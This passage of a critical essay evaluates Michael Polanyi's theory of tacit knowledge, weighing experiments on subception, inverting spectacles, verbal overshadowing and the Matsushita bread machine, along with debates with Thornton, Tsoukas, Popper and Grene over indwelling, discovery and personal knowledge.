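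In 1956 Charles Eriksen and James Kuethe gave people a shock whenever they answered certain words with particular associations. People learnt to avoid those associations. Some realised what was happening and avoided the shocks deliberately, but many did not know they were doing so. Polanyi thought this unknowing avoidance resembled a skill, because these people had invented a practical operation without being able to say how it worked.

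The 1959 experiment by Ralph Hefferline and colleagues went further, because people silenced a noise with muscle twitches they could not feel. People told to make a tiny movement of the thumb mostly failed, because their deliberate movements were too large. Polanyi thought the experiment answered critics of his account of perception, such as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who said that people cannot project bodily processes onto the objects they see if they never feel those processes. Polanyi replied that unfelt events in the body can guide behaviour, and he extended subsidiary awareness to events in the brain. Preston objects that if people are "aware" of their own neural traces, it is hard to name anything they are not aware of. Polanyi answered this kind of worry by saying he meant only that such events affect what people see. That is a reasonable claim about brain events, but "awareness"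 is then a misleading word for it.

Inverting spectacles provide a different kind of evidence, because the explicit rule is simple. In the 1890s George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, and after eight days he could find his way about. People whose spectacles swap left and right know that whatever they see on the right is really on the left. This rule hardly helps them, because it takes too long to apply and they go on reacting to what they see. With persistence they learn to get about, but they cannot say how they do it.

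Experiments by Snyder and Pronko in 1952, and by Ivo Kohler in Innsbruck, showed that the image seen by a wearer of inverting spectacles does not turn the right way round again, as psychologists had long assumed it did. One of Snyder and Pronko's subjects was looking out from a tall building when someone asked whether things looked upside down. The subject wished nobody had asked. Things did look upside down compared with how they used to, but the subject had been quite unaware of it until then.

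Collins could argue, as he did about the bicycle, that the rule for the spectacles fails only because people apply it too slowly. Faster calculation would tell wearers where to reach, but it would not make them stop noticing that the world is upside down. Polanyi's explanation at least accounts for why they stop noticing. He thought sight and muscular feeling had fused into a new way of seeing, which the ordinary words "up" and "down" no longer described properly.

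The shock experiments have held up less well. Eriksen, who had run one of them, was the leading critic of subception. He pointed out that people who glimpse part of a syllable may name the wrong one and still have seen enough to be alarmed. A second guess might reveal what they had seen. Polanyi wrote that Eriksen ended the dispute in 1960 by confirming subception. In his review that year, *Discrimination and Learning without Awareness*, Eriksen accepted the results of the experiment but found no convincing evidence that people respond to anything too faint for them to report. He concluded that what people say is as sensitive a measure as any other.

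More recent work on fear supports Eriksen's caution. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* (2020), Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard assessed 41 studies in which experimenters tried to hide the link between a signal and something unpleasant. Studies with better methods were less likely to conclude that people had learnt the link unawares, and Mertens and Engelhard found no convincing evidence that anyone had. Their review does not cover skills or the spectacles, and Polanyi said in 1966 that he would not have relied so much on subception without richer evidence from elsewhere. But he had also told his audience at Duke that these experiments studied the elementary act on which all tacit knowing is based, and psychologists have not established that act nearly as firmly as he supposed.

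### Can knowledge be tacit?

The philosopher Tim Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, describes a problem with the idea of tacit knowledge. It is unclear that a person knows anything if nobody can say what they know, but if somebody can say it, the knowledge no longer seems tacit.

At Duke, Polanyi addressed the problem that people who speak of things they know and cannot tell seem to contradict themselves, because they have just told us about them. He replied that in the shock experiments nobody has to claim knowledge that they themselves cannot tell. The experimenter can list the shock syllables and observes that the subject reacts to them, while the subject cannot identify them.

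This removes the contradiction, but only because the experimenter can state what the subject cannot. It therefore supports only the weak reading of "unspecifiable", as the bicycle example did. Preston argues that Polanyi's own explanation of the word also supports only that reading.

The reply also assumes that the subject's reaction is a kind of knowledge, but a sceptic can say that sweating at a syllable is just a reflex. Recognising a face is a better example for Polanyi, because it is a judgement that can be right or wrong. If a witness picks the right man out of several line-ups, it would be unreasonable to deny that the witness knows what the man looks like.

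Thornton agrees that there is tacit knowledge but thinks Polanyi misdescribes it. Polanyi wrote that he could recognise his own macintosh among twenty others while being "focally quite ignorant" of the details he went by. Thornton sees no reason to accept that Polanyi was ignorant of them. The owner may be looking straight at the sleeve and shoulder, and may say "it's the way it looks here" without a tailor's vocabulary. On this view, people can show what they know, but only on the spot and only to someone able to see what they mean. This fits the recognition of many faces rather well, since people do say there is something about a man's mouth, and they are attending to the mouth when they say it. Thornton also doubts that there is always an answer to how someone recognises a thing. A person may simply see that a patch is red. Optics and neurology can explain how that is possible, but the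 person was not relying on that explanation.

Gulick goes further and denies that people put a face together from nose, eyes and hair. He says they recognise the pattern directly, and cites AI's success in identifying people by facial patterns. This comparison gives his claim little support, because such software still combines information from many points in an image. At most, it suggests that people may rely on parts of the face that have no names, which would also explain why a file of eyes, lips and chins works so badly.

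### Putting a face into words

Polanyi claimed in 1966 that the ability to recognise specimens by their appearance cannot be put into words "nor even conveyed by pictures". Chick-sexing, a favourite example of philosophers, suggests that this is only partly true. Poultry farmers want to know the sex of chicks as soon as they hatch. Thornton reports that a newly qualified sexer can sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy, and one with years of practice can sort over 1,000 an hour with 98% accuracy. The theory of the anatomical differences is simple, and many learners used diagrams, which they later outgrew, although some accounts suggest that sexers have no idea how they do it. The diagrams evidently conveyed something, but learners still needed four to six weeks of instruction and practice.

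Polanyi's theory gives some reason to expect that describing a face makes it harder to recognise, because a description directs attention to the features. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported such an effect in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990). After watching a video of a bank robbery, some people described the robber while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up.

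In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment to a plan fixed in advance and published the results as a *Registered Replication Report*. Describing the robber straight after the video reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points, but describing him 20 minutes later reduced them by 16. These line-ups always included the robber, so describing him might merely have made people more reluctant to choose anyone. Brent Wilson, Travis Seale-Carlisle and Laura Mickes checked this in 2018 by adding line-ups without him. An immediate description made no difference to how well people told the guilty man from the innocent, but a delayed one made them worse at it.

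The effect is therefore real, but its timing does not fit Polanyi's explanation very well. If attending to the features spoiled recognition, describing the face immediately should spoil it too. In both cases, people have also stopped describing the face by the time they see the line-up, and Polanyi himself held that taking a face apart deepens one's understanding of it if one then puts it back together. A simpler explanation is that after 20 minutes people describe a face they are starting to forget, and their poor description interferes with their memory of it. These witnesses had also seen a stranger only once, on video. Polanyi's best example was a familiar face, and it would be surprising if describing an old friend made anyone less able to recognise them.

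## Indwelling, and the claim that all knowledge rests on tacit knowing

Polanyi used the term "indwelling" for relying on something much as we rely on our own bodies. He thought people do this with the features of a face when they recognise it. His clearest example is the stick that a blind man uses to feel his way.

Someone who feels their way with a stick for the first time notices it jerk against their palm and fingers. They attend to these jerks, which mean very little to them. With practice, they learn to understand the jerks as knocks against outside objects, and begin to feel those objects at the end of the stick. The hand still receives every jerk, but the person now relies on the jerks to attend to whatever the stick is touching. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi described this as a change in the quality of the sensation together with a "transposition in space". A rower similarly feels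 the blade of the oar tearing the water, and anyone can get a mild version of the effect by running a pencil over cloth and then wood with their eyes shut.

Polanyi explained the stick by comparing it with the body. The neurologist Russell Brain had noticed that some patients feel part of their own body to be an external object, and asked how people normally tell the two apart. He suggested the difference is that people can drop a small object but not a hand. Polanyi answered that people also distinguish their bodies from objects they cannot drop. On his account, the body is special because people know it almost entirely by relying on it to attend to something else. A practised user knows a stick in much the same way, and in that respect the stick has become part of the body.

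Polanyi supports this with a criterion for what counts as part of a person's bodily equipment, and the stick more or less meets it. But the features of a friend's face also meet it while one is recognising the friend, and it would be strange to say that one's body extends to the friend's face. Polanyi accepted something close to this implication, and by 1966 he held that to comprehend any whole is to dwell in its parts. "Dwelling in" a thing then means little more than relying on it, and the comparison with the body no longer adds much.

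The comparison is more useful for an old puzzle about perception. A physiologist who mapped everything that happens in a man's eyes and brain while he looks at a tree still wouldn't see what the man sees. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* says this is because the physiologist looks at these processes, whereas the man attends from them to the tree. Polanyi compared the man to someone admiring the moons of Jupiter through a telescope, and the physiologist to someone studying how the telescope's lenses bend the light. This distinction explains why the two have different experiences, but not why processes in a brain produce any experience at all, a problem Polanyi had expressly set aside in 1962.

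### Words, cultures and other minds

Polanyi treated words as tools of the same kind. A speaker who says "table" normally attends to the table and hardly notices the sound. If the speaker repeats the word twenty times, attending carefully to the sound and to the movement of the lips and tongue, its meaning fades and finally disappears. Polanyi concluded that a word in use is transparent, like a telescope, and becomes opaque when someone attends to the word itself.

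The effect is real (psychologists call it semantic satiation), but the speaker in this exercise both attends to the word and repeats it. A poet can listen closely to the sound of a word once and still know what the word means. Repetition may therefore cause much of the loss of meaning that Polanyi attributed to attention.

Learning a theory can also be like learning to use the stick. Tsoukas quotes Polanyi's description of a medical student taking a course on chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the shadows of the heart and ribs with "a few spidery blotches between them", and the experts seem to be making things up. After some weeks the student forgets about the ribs and begins to see the lungs, and eventually scars, infections and signs of disease. The student no longer thinks about radiology but relies on it to look at the patient's chest.

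Polanyi also said that people dwell in their whole cultural heritage, which they absorb through education until they see the world in its terms. This step rests on an analogy that is weak at an important point. A man who misjudges a wall with his stick will soon walk into it, but a person brought up with a mistaken view of the world may never meet such definite evidence of the mistake. Polanyi's own example was the Azande of Central Africa, who consult a poison oracle. He quoted the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard's observation that they "reason excellently in the idioms of their beliefs" but cannot reason outside them. If a culture is a tool for making contact with reality, its users need some way to find out when it has failed.

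Polanyi had a stronger argument for indwelling when it came to knowing other minds. Chess players enter into a master's thinking by replaying the master's games, and a novice tries to combine a craftsman's movements as the craftsman does. Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only outward behaviour, thought they could study people without entering into their minds in this way. Polanyi replied that they could not identify intelligent behaviour without first recognising the mind at work in it. Pavlov's followers, he said, equated eating with the expectation of food because both make an animal salivate.

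The German philosophers Wilhelm Dilthey and Theodor Lipps had already held that people know human beings and works of art by indwelling. Polanyi extended this to the natural sciences and said the difference was one of degree, with indwelling less deep when someone observes a star. But astronomers and chess players have little in common beyond relying on some things to attend to others. Indwelling is a plausible account of how people understand one another because it involves imaginative re-enactment, and an astronomer doesn't re-enact anything the star is doing.

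### Why "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable"

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge", so wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable. He argued that people must understand a statement and apply it before they know anything by it. Somebody can define the words for them, but they must then understand the definition. They could follow a rule for applying the statement, but they would have to apply that rule as well. At some point a person has to understand and act without the help of any further statement.

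Maps are a simple case. As Tsoukas explains, people using a map must find where they are on it, find their destination, and match the route to the stations and street corners around them. Printing more on the map will not do the matching for them. Similarly, Newton's laws can predict where a planet will be only after somebody has taken readings from instruments. The planet is rarely exactly where predicted, so somebody must then decide whether the discrepancy matters. Ray (2009), in *Rethinking Polanyi's Concept of Tacit Knowledge*, takes a version of this argument from Gilbert Ryle. Speakers cannot plan in words everything they are going to say, because they would need another plan for the wording of the first.

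This argument is sound, but it establishes less than Polanyi wanted. It shows that people always use some ability that they are not reading off from a statement, but not that there is any ability they could never describe. People might describe each of their abilities in turn while relying on others to do so, just as someone with two cameras can photograph each one with the other.

The argument also does not show that what a person learns from a statement is tacit. A passenger who reads that the train leaves at 9.14 needs to be able to read, but the timetable gives the departure time in full. Polanyi's phrase "rooted in" is consistent with this. In 1962, however, he had made the stronger claim that if all knowing relies on a tacit process, then all knowledge ultimately has "the structure of tacit knowledge". That does not follow, because knowledge can rely on a tacit process without sharing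 its structure.

One could also ask why the underlying ability should count as knowledge. A pocket calculator applies the rules of addition without using further rules, and nobody credits it with tacit knowing. Polanyi could reply that the figures on its display mean nothing until a person reads them. This is a good reply, but it turns his argument into one about meaning and understanding rather than the application of rules in general. He also called any attempt to control thought completely by explicit rules "self-contradictory, systematically misleading and culturally destructive", but the argument supports at most the charge of self-contradiction.

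### Can companies convert tacit knowledge?

Many managers learned of tacit knowledge in a form Polanyi might not have recognised. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued that companies create knowledge by converting it between tacit and explicit forms. An apprentice acquires a master's tacit knowledge by imitation. People make tacit knowledge explicit by expressing it in concepts, models or metaphors. They can then combine it with other explicit knowledge, and others can absorb the result until it becomes tacit again.

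Their main example, which Tsoukas quotes at length, is a bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita launched in 1987. An early prototype made poor bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel to learn how he kneaded. Her loaves were quite different from his even though both used the same materials, and she failed repeatedly before she acquired the skill. Neither she nor the baker could explain the technique systematically, but she described the movement to the engineers as a "twisting stretch" and told them when the propeller should move faster or more strongly. The engineers also went to the hotel and kneaded dough themselves. After a year of trial and error, the team added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as the propeller turned, and the machine reproduced the baker's stretch.

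Tsoukas denies that Tanaka converted anything. While kneading, she relied on countless particulars to attend to the dough. If she attended to the particulars to describe them, she would be thinking about kneading, a different activity, and could state only the technical part of her skill. On his account, Tanaka had learnt to do the "twisting stretch" without knowing it, and found the phrase when her conversations with the engineers made her notice how the baker had been guiding her attention. Ray objects that Nonaka and Takeuchi's idea of explicit knowledge as words or numbers "that anyone can understand" would require a perfect language, and asks how anyone could learn such a language or use it to say something new without risking misunderstanding.

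The critics are right that the phrase did not contain the skill, since the engineers had to work the dough themselves before they could make much sense of the phrase. But Tsoukas has not shown that part of the skill is beyond words. Describing a walk is different from walking, and that does not mean the description must leave something out. Matsushita's specifications also produced good bread, though they covered ribs and a propeller and not what the baker's hands relied on. The team seems to have found a second way of stretching dough, using Tanaka's skill to judge when they had succeeded. "Conversion" is a poor name for this, but Nonaka and Takeuchi were right that a company can get a practical result from a skill that nobody has fully described.

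Polanyi opposed the claim of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) that computers could reproduce thought. He argued in 1966 that they could do so only if mental processes consisted of explicitly identifiable steps, whereas people recognise much of mental life only tacitly. However, machine face recognition shows that a mechanism can carry out a skill that people have but cannot describe. Polanyi would still have refused to ascribe thought or feeling to a machine, however well it performed.

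### Searching for what one does not know

Polanyi first became interested in tacit powers because he thought no rules could explain how scientists find good ideas. Hosinski (1983) recounts in *Process, Insight, and Empirical Method* that Polanyi connected this with a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* in *The Tacit Dimension*. Searching for the solution to a problem seems absurd, because if people know what they are looking for, there is no problem, and if they don't know, they cannot expect to find it. Plato answered that learning is recollection, while Polanyi answered that people can know things they cannot yet tell. Scientists sense that certain facts belong together before they can say how, and this sense guides their search.

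In *Science, Faith and Society*, Polanyi compared the scientist to someone woken at night by odd noises. The sleeper feels that something is wrong before having any theory of what it is, makes some guesses, hears what might be a footstep, then decides there is a burglar and gets up to check. Research is usually slower. Polanyi adopted four stages that go back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own discoveries. The mathematician works consciously on a problem, then seems to be stuck, then suddenly sees the solution, often while resting or distracted, and finally verifies it. Polanyi said the sudden insight crosses a "logical gap" because nobody can get from the problem to the solution by following fixed steps.

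Plato's puzzle is weaker support for this than Polanyi supposed. In *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, the philosopher Michael Bradie argued that one can easily resolve Polanyi's version of it without appealing to tacit knowing. One way is to notice that people can know what would count as an answer without knowing the answer. Someone looking for a whole number whose square is 1,369 has an explicit test, and will recognise 37 on reaching it. The mathematician George Pólya's advice to "look at the unknown", which Polanyi quoted and found paradoxical, may likewise only mean that problem-solvers should keep in mind what the problem asks for.

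His answer is more convincing when scientists have no such test. The sleeper did not start with a list of conditions that an explanation of the noises had to meet, and a chemist choosing a research problem cannot look up which one will be worth ten years' work. Some people do seem to choose better than others without being able to say how. But to show that their hunches contain knowledge, someone would have to write them down in advance and count how many came true. Polanyi relied mainly on the recollections of people who had succeeded. He was more cautious in 1966, when he called scientific intuition a "work-a-day skill" for guessing "with a chance of guessing right".

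Herbert Simon, in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, argued that discovery needs no theory of its own because scientists make discoveries through ordinary problem-solving. Polanyi also thought discovery was continuous with more ordinary abilities, and wrote that the transition from perception to discovery is "unbroken". But he denied that anyone could fully state how these abilities work, and the *Meno* puzzle doesn't settle whether he was right.

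### Popper's charge and Polanyi's defence

If scientists cannot state what guides them, other people may have to take their word for it. Karl Popper attacked "obscurantist faith in the expert's special skill", and in the expert's personal knowledge and authority, at the end of a preface to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He didn't say whom he meant, but Hosinski notes that he later confirmed it was Polanyi. Marjorie Grene recalls in *The Personal And The Subjective* that Popper chaired a London meeting "with inimitable rudeness and no understanding" when Polanyi spoke there against the philosophical cult of doubt. Grene was Polanyi's collaborator, so she was hardly neutral.

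Popper and Polanyi agreed that no formal procedure produces hypotheses. Popper therefore left the origin of hypotheses to psychology and looked for the logic of science in testing. Polanyi replied that testing takes personal judgement too. For example, chemists kept the periodic table, which was supposed to arrange the elements by increasing weight, even though argon is heavier than potassium, the next element. Under a strict rule of refutation, they would have had to give it up. Polanyi also doubted that one can separate psychology from logic so neatly. Seeing an object as one of a familiar kind is a psychological event, but it can be correct or mistaken, and in that respect it resembles an inference.

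This shows that scientists need judgement, but Popper worried about whose judgement others must accept, and why. Polanyi's defence depends on distinguishing the personal from the subjective. People merely undergo subjective states, such as an ache or a pleasant taste. Knowledge is personal when someone actively commits to a claim, under standards they regard as independent of them, and holds that everyone ought to accept it. Polanyi called this last feature "universal intent". Grene cites two of Polanyi's animal examples. A rat that drinks sweet but useless saccharin solution is having a subjective experience, whereas a fish that takes an angler's bait makes a reasonable error about something outside itself.

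The distinction answers the charge that personal knowledge is a matter of whim, because telling everyone that a theory is true invites objections in a way that reporting a taste for saccharin does not. But the distinction does not help anyone tell a true hunch from a false one, since mistaken scientists also have universal intent. Polanyi meant both his theory of adsorption and the theory that radiation sets off chemical reactions to hold for everyone, and the second was wrong.

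Grene accepts the idea of commitment but sees the difficulty. She points out that the Azande believe in their oracle with as much universal intent as scientists have. Late in *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi classes their reasoning as the correct use of a false system, which gives it only "subjective validity". She objects that anyone could dismiss an opponent this way, and asks what has become of Polanyi's admission that he might be wrong. In her view, commitment offers "a precarious foothold rather than a firm foundation".

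Others doubt that Polanyi's account of truth extends beyond one person's beliefs. He wrote that when he calls a fact true, he is saying what he believes and what the consensus ought therefore to be, and that only he can speak of truth in this sense. Sanders (1996), in *Criticism, Contact with Reality and Truth*, thinks this comes "dangerously close" to solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. Ray thinks only faith saves Polanyi from it. Ray would give up the hidden reality that Polanyi's scientists seek and speak only of accounts that work in people's shared experience. But that would make it harder to say what the chemists of the 1920s got wrong about adsorption, since Polanyi's theory did not work for them.

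Dale Cannon offers a more sympathetic reading in *Construing Polanyi's Tacit Knowing as Knowing by Acquaintance*. He takes Polanyi to recommend that inquirers trust their search until they have good reason to doubt it, because people who try too hard to avoid error will miss a good deal of truth. This is sensible advice for someone starting a project, but it depends on good reasons for doubt turning up, and inquirers absorbed in a theory are badly placed to notice them. Sanders argues that criticism is vital after people accept a theory and while they are relying on it, since many trusted theories have turned out to be false.

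Polanyi described signs that a scientist has made contact with reality. Sanders, following the philosopher Esther Meek, lists among them the coherence of the clues and a feeling that the result will keep being confirmed in surprising ways. But Polanyi also wrote, in a passage Hosinski quotes, that a surmised truth may take on "the sharp outlines of certainty" and then dissolve under further thought or experiment. The feeling evidently comes with false theories too. Polanyi relied on the scientific community as a further check, through training, peer review and the slow formation of consensus. These catch many errors, but for decades they also worked against his theory of adsorption.

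Polanyi's remarks on Ames's crooked room suggest a better test of a belief than how strongly anyone holds it. Knowing about the trick does not dispel the illusion, but viewers who are allowed to tap the walls with a stick eventually see the room's real shape. Scientists can test their claims in similar ways, such as repeating an experiment, measuring the same thing by an independent method and checking predictions. Polanyi pointed out that false statements have sometimes passed all three tests, but that is a reason to keep testing, as Popper would have agreed.
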